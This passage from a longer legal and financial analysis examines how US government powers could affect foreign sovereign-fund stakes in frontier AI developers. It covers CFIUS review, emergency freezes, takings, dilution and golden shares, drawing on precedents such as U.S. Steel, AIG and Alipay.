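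Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015) took a less favourable view in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*. They compared 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 by private financial investors. Share prices rose after both, but by less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. Over the next three years, the companies sovereign funds had bought into also had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth. This discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The researchers concluded that political influence lowers a company's value.

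The discount may instead arise because sovereign funds bought into companies that were already heading for trouble. For example, several funds put billions of dollars into Western banks just before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Bortolotti and colleagues still found the discount after adjusting for company and deal characteristics, but a fund may have reasons for buying that such data do not capture.

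*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) covers 2,662 investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose shares were expensive relative to earnings, and those valuations fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers showed the opposite pattern. This is evidence that political involvement makes a fund a worse investor, which is a problem for the fund's own country more than for the companies it invests in.

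These researchers would clearly call MGX a political fund, since its chairman is a national security adviser. Its $20 billion gain on Anthropic does not fit the pattern of poor timing so far. MGX has only a small stake in Anthropic and no board seat, so the conditions under which Bortolotti and colleagues found the largest discounts are also absent. OpenAI's board is closed to MGX as well.

The studies are therefore mildly reassuring about small stakes in companies that founders or trusts control. They provide little evidence about favours that a fund wins from the host government, such as permission to buy chips, because such a favour need not lower the company's share price and might even raise it. There were also no companies available to study that combined control through special shares with products of such military importance.

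### Full ownership without full control

A foreign company that buys every share avoids sharing power with founders and trusts, but it may still not get control. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, bought all of U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it after the companies gave the US government a "golden share", a single share with special powers and no claim on profits.

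Nippon Steel receives all of U.S. Steel's profits, but the golden share lets the U.S. president appoint one director and veto a list of decisions. U.S. Steel needs permission to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad, cut a promised $11 billion of investment or close certain plants before agreed dates.

The government relied on this power within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the 800 or so workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that the administration would not allow it and was prepared to use the golden share. U.S. Steel reversed the decision, so its Japanese owner had to keep running an operation that the company's managers had wanted to stop.

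A golden share in an AI developer could cover where it builds data centres, which countries it sells to or whether it releases a model. Any of these decisions could affect profits far more than one steel plant does. Nippon Steel took part in the negotiations and could have walked away from the purchase. GIC and MGX have already paid for their shares, and they would probably not have the votes to stop Anthropic's founders and board from giving the US government a golden share in return for contracts or lighter regulation.

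## What United States law lets the government do to a foreign shareholder

A golden share requires the company's agreement, but the US government has other powers it can use without anyone's consent. These range from requiring a developer to fill government orders first to taking an enemy's shares without payment. A foreign holder's protection depends on which power the government uses. For example, a friendly investor can claim the market price of shares that Congress takes, but usually nothing for shares that the president freezes for ten years.

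| Power | Who decides, and on what finding | What the holder loses | Payment | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production order | President, if it promotes national defence | No shares, but perhaps some profit | Government pays the company for what it supplies | Whether the order fits the law |
| CFIUS condition | CFIUS, if the investment poses a security risk | Access to information, board rights | None | Mainly whether the procedure was fair |
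| Forced sale | President, on credible evidence of a threat from the owner | Later profits | Whatever a buyer pays | Mainly whether the procedure was fair |
| Emergency freeze | President, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Use of the shares and dividends | Usually none | Whether the freeze fits the law and has some evidence behind it |
| Taking by statute | Congress, for a public use | The shares | Market value | The amount, and whether Congress approved |
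| Wartime seizure | President, in a declared war | The shares | None for an enemy | Whether the owner is an enemy |

### Action against the whole company

In 2026 the government took two measures against Anthropic itself. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its contract terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

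The label is based on a 2018 law governing agencies' technology purchases. An agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, although the agency can postpone both in an emergency. The supplier can then challenge the decision in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

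A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against its speech, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

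The second measure was briefer but affected more customers. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's IPO filing lists a return of the restrictions as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company has little chance of overturning one quickly.

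Measures like these hurt every owner in proportion to their stake. If the Pentagon's label cut Anthropic's value by $50 billion, a fund with 1 percent would lose $500 million. Shareholders generally cannot sue over harm done to their company. Foreigners directly own only about 4 to 11 percent of Anthropic, so American holders would bear at least $44 billion of the loss. Former judges, retired officers, industry associations, a group of investors, and employees of OpenAI and Google all supported Anthropic in the appeals court. They would have much less reason to support a Gulf fund whose shares the government had frozen.

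The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, also applies to the company. It lets the president require a business to accept government orders and fill them first when this promotes national defence. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to use it against Anthropic in February. Dario Amodei replied that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. No court has decided whether the president can use the act to make a developer change how its model behaves, rather than supply an existing product sooner.

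Shareholders keep their shares under such an order, and the government pays for what it buys. But shareholders may lose profit if the order uses computing capacity that other customers would have paid more for. The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The power over orders will also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing it.

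### Conditions and forced sales

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, deals with the foreign holder directly. It can review any transaction that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. SpaceX is clearly such a business, because its rockets are subject to export controls, and Anthropic and OpenAI very probably are too.

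No minimum percentage applies to these smaller investments. CFIUS has jurisdiction if the investor gets any of the following:

- technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer there, or the right to nominate either
- a part in decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, beyond voting its shares

The rules therefore cover a fund with 0.1 percent of a developer and an observer on its board, but not a fund with 1 percent and no special rights. CFIUS probably can't review GIC's and MGX's stakes in Anthropic unless a side agreement gave the funds additional rights. SoftBank is more exposed because the exemption for passive holdings stops at 10 percent of the votes, and SoftBank owns about 13 percent of OpenAI and has negotiated conditions on its funding.

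Most filings are voluntary. A fund mostly owned by a foreign government must file before buying at least 25 percent of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses, but no Gulf or Singaporean fund is known to be near that level at a frontier developer. Some deals involving export-controlled technology also require a filing.

Once it accepts a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal and can add a 45-day investigation. It can then attach conditions, such as denying the investor access to technical information. The investor receives no payment for the rights it gives up. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 25 notices in 2025 that led to conditions, about 12 percent of the total.

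Only the president can block a deal or order a sale, and the president has 15 days to decide after CFIUS refers the case. According to Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, the president must find "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might act in a way that threatens national security, and must also find that other laws, apart from emergency powers, are inadequate to deal with the threat. An owner ordered to sell keeps the proceeds. A fund with listed Anthropic shares could sell near the market price, so it would lose only the later profits.

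An investor that never reported its deal can face such an order years later, though any one deal is unlikely to lead to one. CFIUS's power to call in a transaction for review never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui International to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video equipment that it had bought in 2020. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS said it had identified thousands of possible unreported transactions, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

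Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the government normally cannot reopen it unless the investor gave false information or broke a condition. Outsiders do not know which funds have this protection for their AI shares, because the filings are confidential. The committee's 2025 figures for critical technology companies include eight filings from the UAE and one each from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic that September, and the Qatari filing may or may not concern that investment.

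The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, in a clause that the district court quoted in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013). President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that courts could still decide whether the process had been fair. The company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond, but this did not give it a right to keep the wind farms.

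Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that opinion, and twelve years later she dissented from the ruling against Anthropic. Together, the two cases suggest that a company can count on no more than notice and a hearing when the government invokes national security. Takiguchi (2026) cites legal scholarship finding that courts review a president's use of statutory powers much less closely than an agency's.

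The Treasury is making approval faster for investors it trusts. It launched a trial of its Known Investor Program in 2025, and an official expects the full version in 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026). The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes requiring an investor to have made at least three filings in the past three years and to plan another within twelve months. No adversary government could own more than a tenth of the investor, directly or indirectly. The investor also could not knowingly use equipment from companies on certain American blacklists. This rule could exclude a Gulf fund that still had Huawei equipment in its offices.

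The programme would mostly save time, since CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the transactions it reviewed over the previous five years. The Treasury has said joining will not guarantee any particular outcome. It also would not help a fund whose shares the president froze under a different law.

### Freezing shares in an emergency

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to rein in broader powers that presidents had been using outside wartime (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. It has no minimum stake and no exemption for passive investors, so it covers the small holdings that CFIUS cannot reach.

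A shareholder whose shares are frozen still owns them but cannot sell them, vote them or spend the dividends, which go into a blocked account. Suppose the United States froze a fund's 1 percent stake in a developer that paid $200 billion a year in dividends. After ten years the account would hold $20 billion plus interest. If the government then lifted the freeze, the fund could spend that money and could again sell or vote its shares. It would have lost both the shares and the dividends if the government had confiscated the stake at the start.

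The difference matters less if the fund needs the money in the meantime. A country that holds AI shares as insurance might find the payout frozen just when it needs it. Freezes can also last for decades, as with some Cuban property that has been frozen since 1963.

Owners rarely get compensation when the government freezes their property. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), a Cypriot businessman held stock options in an American energy company. The Treasury had frozen his property under its sanctions on Libya and refused him permission to exercise the options, which then expired. A federal appeals court ruled that this was not a taking under the Constitution and that the government owed him nothing. Shares do not expire, but an owner whose shares are frozen could similarly be unable to sell them as their price collapses.

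In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about Iranian assets, the Supreme Court accepted that presidents can use frozen assets as a "bargaining chip" against a hostile country. Legally, then, foreign shares can serve as the kind of hostage that bargaining theorists describe. The Court has set some limits on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, ruling in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs, but the act's central purpose is freezing foreign property.

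A shareholder can ask a court to decide whether the statute authorizes the freeze and whether the government had a reasonable basis for it. This is difficult when the evidence is classified, because the U.S. Code lets the government show it to the judge without the shareholder or its lawyers present.

In 2001, Congress gave the president the power to confiscate foreigners' property when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or its nationals. The president can use this power without a declaration of war, but only against foreigners who planned, aided or joined in the hostilities or attack. It would not apply to an ally such as the UAE, though it could if the ally became hostile.

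### Taking shares by statute

No existing law lets the president take shares held by a friendly country's fund in peacetime, so Congress would have to pass one. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would still require just compensation and a "public use", but courts interpret that term broadly. A shareholder would therefore have little chance of stopping the taking and would mostly argue about the price.

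The clause protects foreigners too. In 1917 the US government took over a Russian shipping company's contracts for two ships being built in America. By the time the company sued for more money, the United States did not recognise the Soviet government, and a lower court dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). It called the company an "alien friend", meaning a foreigner whose country is not at war with the United States, and held that it was entitled to just compensation. That right did not depend on diplomatic recognition or on how Russia treated American property.

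The ruling helps SoftBank and Samsung but gives less certain protection to a government-owned fund. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit held that foreign states are not "persons" with a right to due process under the Fifth Amendment. The Takings Clause refers to "private property", which the Supreme Court has interpreted to include land owned by an American city. The Court has never decided whether the phrase also includes shares owned by a foreign state. GIC and MGX are companies in their own right, which should help them, though courts sometimes treat a company as part of the state if the state controls it closely. The Qatar Investment Authority is a state body and would have a weaker case.

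A fund may also have trouble getting into court, because foreigners can normally bring compensation claims in the US Court of Federal Claims only if their own government allows Americans to sue it in its own courts. A Gulf fund would have to show that its government does. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in the Russian case by reading the law that authorized the seizure as allowing the claim.

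Compensation is usually the market value on the day of the taking, so foreign shareholders could still miss the gains from a breakthrough that officials knew about but the market price did not reflect.

A president who acted without Congress would face a stronger challenge. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the authority to do this, and the owners got their mills back within two months of the seizure. *Youngstown* would protect a foreign fund if a president tried to cancel its shares by decree, but it offers little help against a freeze, which Congress has already authorised.

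The government could also try to pay less by taking control of a company without taking its profits. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all the shares would cost $200 million, but taking 51 percent would give the government control for $102 million. To control Anthropic, it would need only the Class F and Class T shares.

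Porcaro thinks compensation for those two shares might be far below the company's market value. Ordinary shareholders could argue that the government had effectively taken their property too. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it warned shareholders in its filing that the trust might act against their financial interests. Porcaro admits the approach is untested and a court might reject it.

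### Enemy property in wartime

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 is the harshest of these laws. It lets the president "vest" enemy property, which means transferring ownership to the US government, which can then sell the property or keep the income. The Supreme Court has long held that the Fifth Amendment does not entitle enemies to payment. The text of the act published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, still includes a section on retaining German and Japanese property and sending the proceeds to the Treasury.

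The power applies only in time of war. Under the act, a war begins when Congress declares it, and Congress last did so in 1942. A friendly foreigner whose property the government takes by mistake can sue to recover it, so a court mainly has to decide whether the owner counts as an enemy. For companies, this depends largely on where they are based or do business.

No known large holder of a frontier developer is close to being an enemy in this sense. The Chinese investors who reportedly bought SpaceX shares through middlemen would risk losing them if Congress declared war on China. They could also lose them in an undeclared war under the 2001 confiscation power, but only if the president found that they had taken part in or aided the hostilities.

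### Which holders could go to arbitration

Some foreign shareholders also have a treaty right to compensation. A treaty is most useful to them if it lets them bring a case before an international tribunal, because they then need neither an American court nor their own government's help.

| Country | Main holders | Agreement with the United States | Can the holder start arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
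| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | Free-trade agreement, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK hynix, SK Telecom | Free-trade agreement, in force since 2012 | Yes |
| Japan | SoftBank | Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation, 1953 | No, but Japan can sue |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, Kingdom Holding | Brief agreement of 1933 | No |
| UAE | MGX | No investment treaty | No |
| Qatar | QIA | No investment treaty | No |

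The Singaporean and South Korean agreements both count shares as investments and government-owned companies as investors. If the United States expropriated GIC's Anthropic stake, GIC could claim the stake's fair market value immediately before the seizure, but it would have to give up any claim for damages in American courts. The treaty would add little to GIC's compensation for a straightforward taking, since the Constitution already requires much the same amount. It could help more with a long freeze, because a tribunal might treat that as indirect expropriation, while American courts usually do not.

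However, the United States would be most likely to invoke national security to justify a freeze. Both agreements let a government take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Under the Singapore agreement, a tribunal might still consider whether the United States was acting in good faith. Under the South Korean agreement, a tribunal cannot consider even that and must find that the exception applies if the United States invokes it. Samsung could therefore lose its right to arbitration as soon as American officials called the seizure a security measure.

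Japan's older treaty has a narrower security exception but is harder to enforce. It requires the United States to promptly pay just compensation for Japanese property it takes. The exception covers only measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and the government invoking it is not the sole judge of what is necessary. SoftBank cannot bring an international case itself. Japan would have to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, and it might hesitate to sue the country that guarantees its defence.

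Iran sued the United States under a similar treaty from 1955. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the court rejected the American security defence and found that the United States had violated Iranian companies' rights. But it had no jurisdiction over the largest claim, for about $1.75 billion in bonds belonging to Iran's central bank, because it did not consider the bank a "company" under the treaty. The United States had already announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty. It could also end its treaty with Japan by giving a year's notice.

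The Gulf funds have the least treaty protection. The 1933 agreement with Saudi Arabia entitles Saudis to treatment no worse than other foreigners receive, but does not provide for arbitration. The United States and the UAE held free-trade talks in the 2000s but did not reach an agreement. Bahrain and Oman have agreements with the United States that let investors go to arbitration, but neither is known to own a significant stake in a frontier developer.

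MGX could try to gain protection under Singapore's treaty with the United States by holding its Anthropic shares through a subsidiary in Singapore. The United States can refuse protection to a company owned by outsiders with no substantial business in Singapore, so MGX would need a real office there, with staff who managed investments. It would also have to move the shares before a dispute began, because tribunals tend to reject claims from investors who restructure once they foresee one.

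## How a stake can lose its value without being seized

A foreign holder can keep every share it bought and still lose much of their value if the company issues new shares to someone else for less than they are worth. Selling new shares at a fair price doesn't cause this loss. Suppose a fund owns 2 percent of a company worth $1,395 billion, so its stake is worth $27.9 billion. If the company sells $105 billion of new shares at a fair price, the buyers' cash raises the company's value to $1,500 billion. The fund then owns 1.86 percent of the company, which is still worth $27.9 billion.

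If the company instead gives a public fund as many new shares as already exist, and gets nothing in return, it is still worth $1,395 billion. The foreign fund's stake falls to 1 percent, worth $13.95 billion.

In general, if a company issues *n* new shares for every existing one, at a fraction *p* of the fair price, each existing share keeps this fraction of its value:

(1 + *n* × *p*) / (1 + *n*)

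At the full price, *p* is 1 and existing holders lose nothing. The table shows the effect on the same $27.9 billion stake when *p* is zero. AIG, an insurer the US government rescued in 2008, did get a loan in return, so the last row illustrates only the arithmetic.

| New owner's share | Similar in size to | Foreign fund's percentage | Value of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | OpenAI's offer to the US government | 1.90% | $26.5 billion |
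| 50% | Bernie Sanders's bill | 1.00% | $13.95 billion |
| 79.9% | The government's stake in AIG | 0.40% | $5.6 billion |

Anthropic's November share sales were close to harmless for existing shareholders. The company issued about 1.42 billion new shares, which reduced the percentage stake of anyone who bought none by roughly 8 percent. Existing holders also sold 23.6 million of their own shares, which caused no dilution. If the first day's closing price was fair, selling at the lower offer price cost existing shareholders only a little over 1 percent of the value of their holdings.

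OpenAI's investors face an unusual source of dilution, a warrant that entitles the OpenAI Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would reduce SoftBank's and MGX's percentage ownership in the scenario where a stake is most valuable as insurance.

### Rights against dilution

A pre-emption right lets a shareholder buy enough of each new issue to keep its percentage. In the first example, the fund would have had to pay $2.1 billion to stay at 2 percent. Delaware companies have to offer the right only if their charter or a contract requires it. Large investors in private companies usually get it by contract and lose it when the company lists. Rijo found an investors' rights agreement, which is where such a right usually appears, among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. Without a pre-emption right, GIC can still buy more Anthropic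 shares on the market, but it has no claim to any part of a new issue.

Anti-dilution clauses protect investors against cheap issues. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which they can later convert into ordinary ones. If the company then sells stock for less than they paid, the clause gives them more ordinary shares for each preferred share. The most common version lowers the conversion price like this:

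new price = old price × (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of shares before the issue, *B* is the number that the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* is the number the company actually issued. Suppose an investor paid $10 each for 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company gives away 100 new ones. The conversion price falls to $5, so the investor can convert into 20 shares. That is 9.5 percent of the new total of 210, instead of the 5 percent it would have had without the clause, and the other shareholders' percentages are smaller as a result.

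This clause would protect investors very well against a free public stake, but it normally ends when the company lists, because preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones. It also doesn't protect an early investor if the company sells shares at half the market price, as long as that is still more than the investor paid.

Listing brings one new protection. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote before a company issues 20 percent or more of its stock below the market price, except in a public offering. A company could still give away 5 percent of its stock without a vote, while giving away 50 percent would require one, though at Anthropic the founders' votes would decide the result.

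Directors' duties also continue after a company goes public. Directors who gave away stock for no good reason could face a lawsuit, but they might argue that the company got government contracts or lighter regulation in return. Anthropic's directors have more discretion because they must also weigh the company's public mission.

A shareholder who sued would also face a procedural problem. In *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a claim over stock sold too cheaply normally belongs to the company that sold it, even when the buyer is its controlling shareholder. Any damages also go to the company, so a public fund that had received half the company's stock in the challenged deal would get half the benefit. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies bar such suits by anyone who holds less than 3 percent of the stock. If SpaceX uses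 that rule, Humain, with 0.24 percent, could not bring such a suit by itself.

### Sanders's bill for a 50 percent stake

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would owe a tax in stock, large enough to leave the government with half of the company. It would have to issue new shares to pay the tax, even if its charter did not allow it.

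The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

Each share would lose the same value whoever owned it, and no clause singles out foreign shareholders, but only Americans would get the payments. An American with $2,000 of AI stock would lose $1,000 and get about that much back every year, while GIC would lose about $7.5 billion on its Anthropic stake and get nothing. If foreigners directly own $55 billion to $170 billion of Anthropic, they would lose about half of that.

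Raising money later would cost existing holders again. For every share the company sold to investors or gave to employees, it would owe the fund a free share. If the company raised $105 billion, buyers would pay less for each share because they would expect it to issue the matching free shares, and $105 billion of value would pass from existing shareholders to the fund. The fund would bear half of that loss itself as an existing shareholder. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

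The fund would also get half of every class of stock, including the classes that carry control. At Anthropic it would have half of the general vote, and the founders' votes would fall from about 57 percent to under 29 percent. An independent commission would vote the shares and choose board members, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of other shareholders' profits. Nobody could sue the board members for doing so, and other shareholders would therefore lose the main legal protection they still have after a company lists its shares.

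Another clause could force some foreign holders to sell their entire stakes. Within 90 days, AI companies would have to separate from all other business, and no entity engaged in another business could "hold" one. The bill does not define "hold". If it means only control, SpaceX would have to split off xAI, and its shareholders would lose half of xAI but keep the rocket business. If it includes minority stakes, SoftBank, Samsung, TSMC, Amazon and Google would all have to sell.

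Because the bill uses a tax, its supporters could argue that the government owes no compensation. Opponents would probably reply that demanding half of a company's stock is effectively a taking. Courts have not ruled on anything quite like it and may not need to soon. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

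### OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration's talks

President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership, though apparently on a smaller scale. On June 5 he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). The administration was reportedly discussing a stake with OpenAI but had not settled the details (Chen, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, 2026). Under the plan described in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Anthropic was not taking part.

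By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the US government 5 percent, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. No completed deal is known as of early December.

How much foreign holders lost would depend on where the donated shares came from. If OpenAI issued new shares, existing holders would be diluted, and SoftBank's $110 billion stake would lose about $5.5 billion in value. SoftBank would lose nothing if the OpenAI Foundation gave up some of its own shares instead. None of the reported plans would treat foreign shareholders differently from American ones.

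A small public stake might even leave foreign shareholders such as SoftBank better off, because the government would profit when the company did and so have a reason to avoid damaging regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) treats this incentive as a conflict of interest, which it is for the public. SoftBank could lose the advantage if the first 5 percent made it easier for the government to ask for more.

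### The terms at Intel

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows what terms a negotiated deal might have. In August 2025 the government acquired 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent, at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. It paid with $8.9 billion of grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. It also got a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business.

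If the $8.9 billion counts as new money, the discount cost the other shareholders about 2 percent of the value of their holdings. If Intel would have received the grants anyway, it gave the shares away, and the cost was nearly 10 percent. The actual cost was probably in between, because Intel had to meet conditions to collect the grants.

SoftBank was one of those shareholders. Four days before the government's deal, it had agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel stock at $23 a share, so it paid a higher price per share than the government and then bore part of the dilution. Even so, by July 2026 the government's stake was worth five times what it had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, and everyone else's shares had risen too. Wilkins and Tucker count more than two dozen such deals and complain that the administration made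 them with little public debate.

### AIG and the Starr lawsuit

AIG's shareholders did much worse. In September 2008 the insurer was days from bankruptcy because it had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion at roughly 12 percent interest, on condition that the government got 79.9 percent of the company. AIG's board accepted, and the government paid $500,000 for the shares. Someone who had owned 10 percent of AIG now owned 2 percent. When the government converted its holdings into ordinary stock in 2011, its share rose to 92 percent, which reduced that 2 percent to about 0.8 percent.

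The government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and put its total profit on the rescue at $22.7 billion. By then Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, had sued the government on behalf of itself and other shareholders. Starr was a Panamanian company run by Maurice Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive. It argued that the government could charge interest on a rescue loan but had no authority to demand ownership.

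Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed with Starr in 2015 but awarded it nothing. He reasoned that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so the shareholders had lost nothing of value. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out even the ruling that the government had acted illegally. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

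Wheeler's reason for awarding nothing would not apply to a healthy AI developer, whose shares would clearly have been worth a great deal without the government's demand. But the appeals court's reason could apply to any developer whose board agreed to the deal. A foreign fund with no directors on the board would depend on directors who may have wanted the government's goodwill or needed its money. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of its computing commitments and private investors stayed away, it could be in much the same negotiating position as AIG.

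### How Yahoo and SoftBank lost Alipay

A holder can also keep its full percentage while the company loses a major asset. In early 2011 Yahoo owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and SoftBank owned about 30 percent. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, was one of its most valuable businesses.

Alibaba moved the legal ownership of Alipay in 2009 and 2010 to a Chinese company controlled by its founder, Jack Ma, for about $50 million. Contracts still gave Alibaba control of Alipay and its profits until Alibaba ended them in early 2011. Ma said that China's central bank was about to license payment companies and that foreign ownership would put Alipay's licence at risk. Yahoo said that Alibaba had made the transfers without telling it or getting its approval. Yahoo disclosed the loss in May, and its share price fell about 7 percent the next day.

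The three companies settled in July. Alibaba would get 37.5 percent of Alipay's value if Alipay went public or Ma's company sold it, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. Until then, Alipay would pay Alibaba fees that included 49.9 percent of its pre-tax profit.

The $6 billion maximum was a serious concession, because Alibaba's shareholders would gain nothing from any rise in Alipay's value above $16 billion. A 2014 agreement removed the limit, and in 2019 Alibaba got a 33 percent stake in Ant, the company built around Alipay. The next year, Ant planned a public offering at a valuation above $300 billion. Regulators stopped the offering, but at that valuation Alibaba's stake would have been worth about $100 billion. Yahoo had sold half of its Alibaba shares back to the company in 2012, so it missed much of the benefit.

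An American developer could do something similar by moving its most capable models into a company that only US citizens could own. If the founders owned the new company, Delaware courts would normally make them prove that the price was fair, which is better protection than Yahoo and SoftBank had. Shareholders would find it harder to win a case if the government had ordered the move for security reasons. Ma also cited regulation to explain his move, and Yahoo and SoftBank settled without a court deciding whether he was right.

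### Taking only Anthropic's control shares

Porcaro describes a cheap takeover in which the government seizes only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares. This would leave the other shareholders' economic claims unchanged. He imagines it happening if Anthropic were close to an especially dangerous technology, or during a war.

The low price he expects is plausible, because courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the founders would keep their ordinary shares. But buyers of companies pay for control. If a court valued control at 2 percent of a $1.5 trillion company, the government would owe $30 billion, and at 20 percent it would owe $300 billion.

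Porcaro thinks other AI companies may be vulnerable too, but SpaceX would cost far more. Elon Musk's Class B shares carry a claim on profits as well as extra votes. To get a majority of the votes, the government would have to take shares equal to at least 18 percent of the company, worth about $230 billion at the valuation in the xAI merger.

Under Anthropic's charter, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days in government hands, because its holder must have at least three founders as members. The government would still have the Class T share and could elect most of the board. But if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concludes, they might also be able to overrule the government. Congress could override the charter, as Sanders's bill would, but a president acting alone would have a weak legal basis for doing so. Engineers could also leave, as Porcaro acknowledges.

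So the plan would work best with an act of Congress and a cooperative workforce, and a government that had both could choose simpler methods. Foreign shareholders would still lose money. If Anthropic earned $100 billion a year and its new directors gave federal agencies $40 billion of services for free, the annual profit attributable to a 2 percent stake would fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, and the holder might have no right to compensation. But American shareholders would lose the same proportion and would probably sue.

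### Taxing foreign investors

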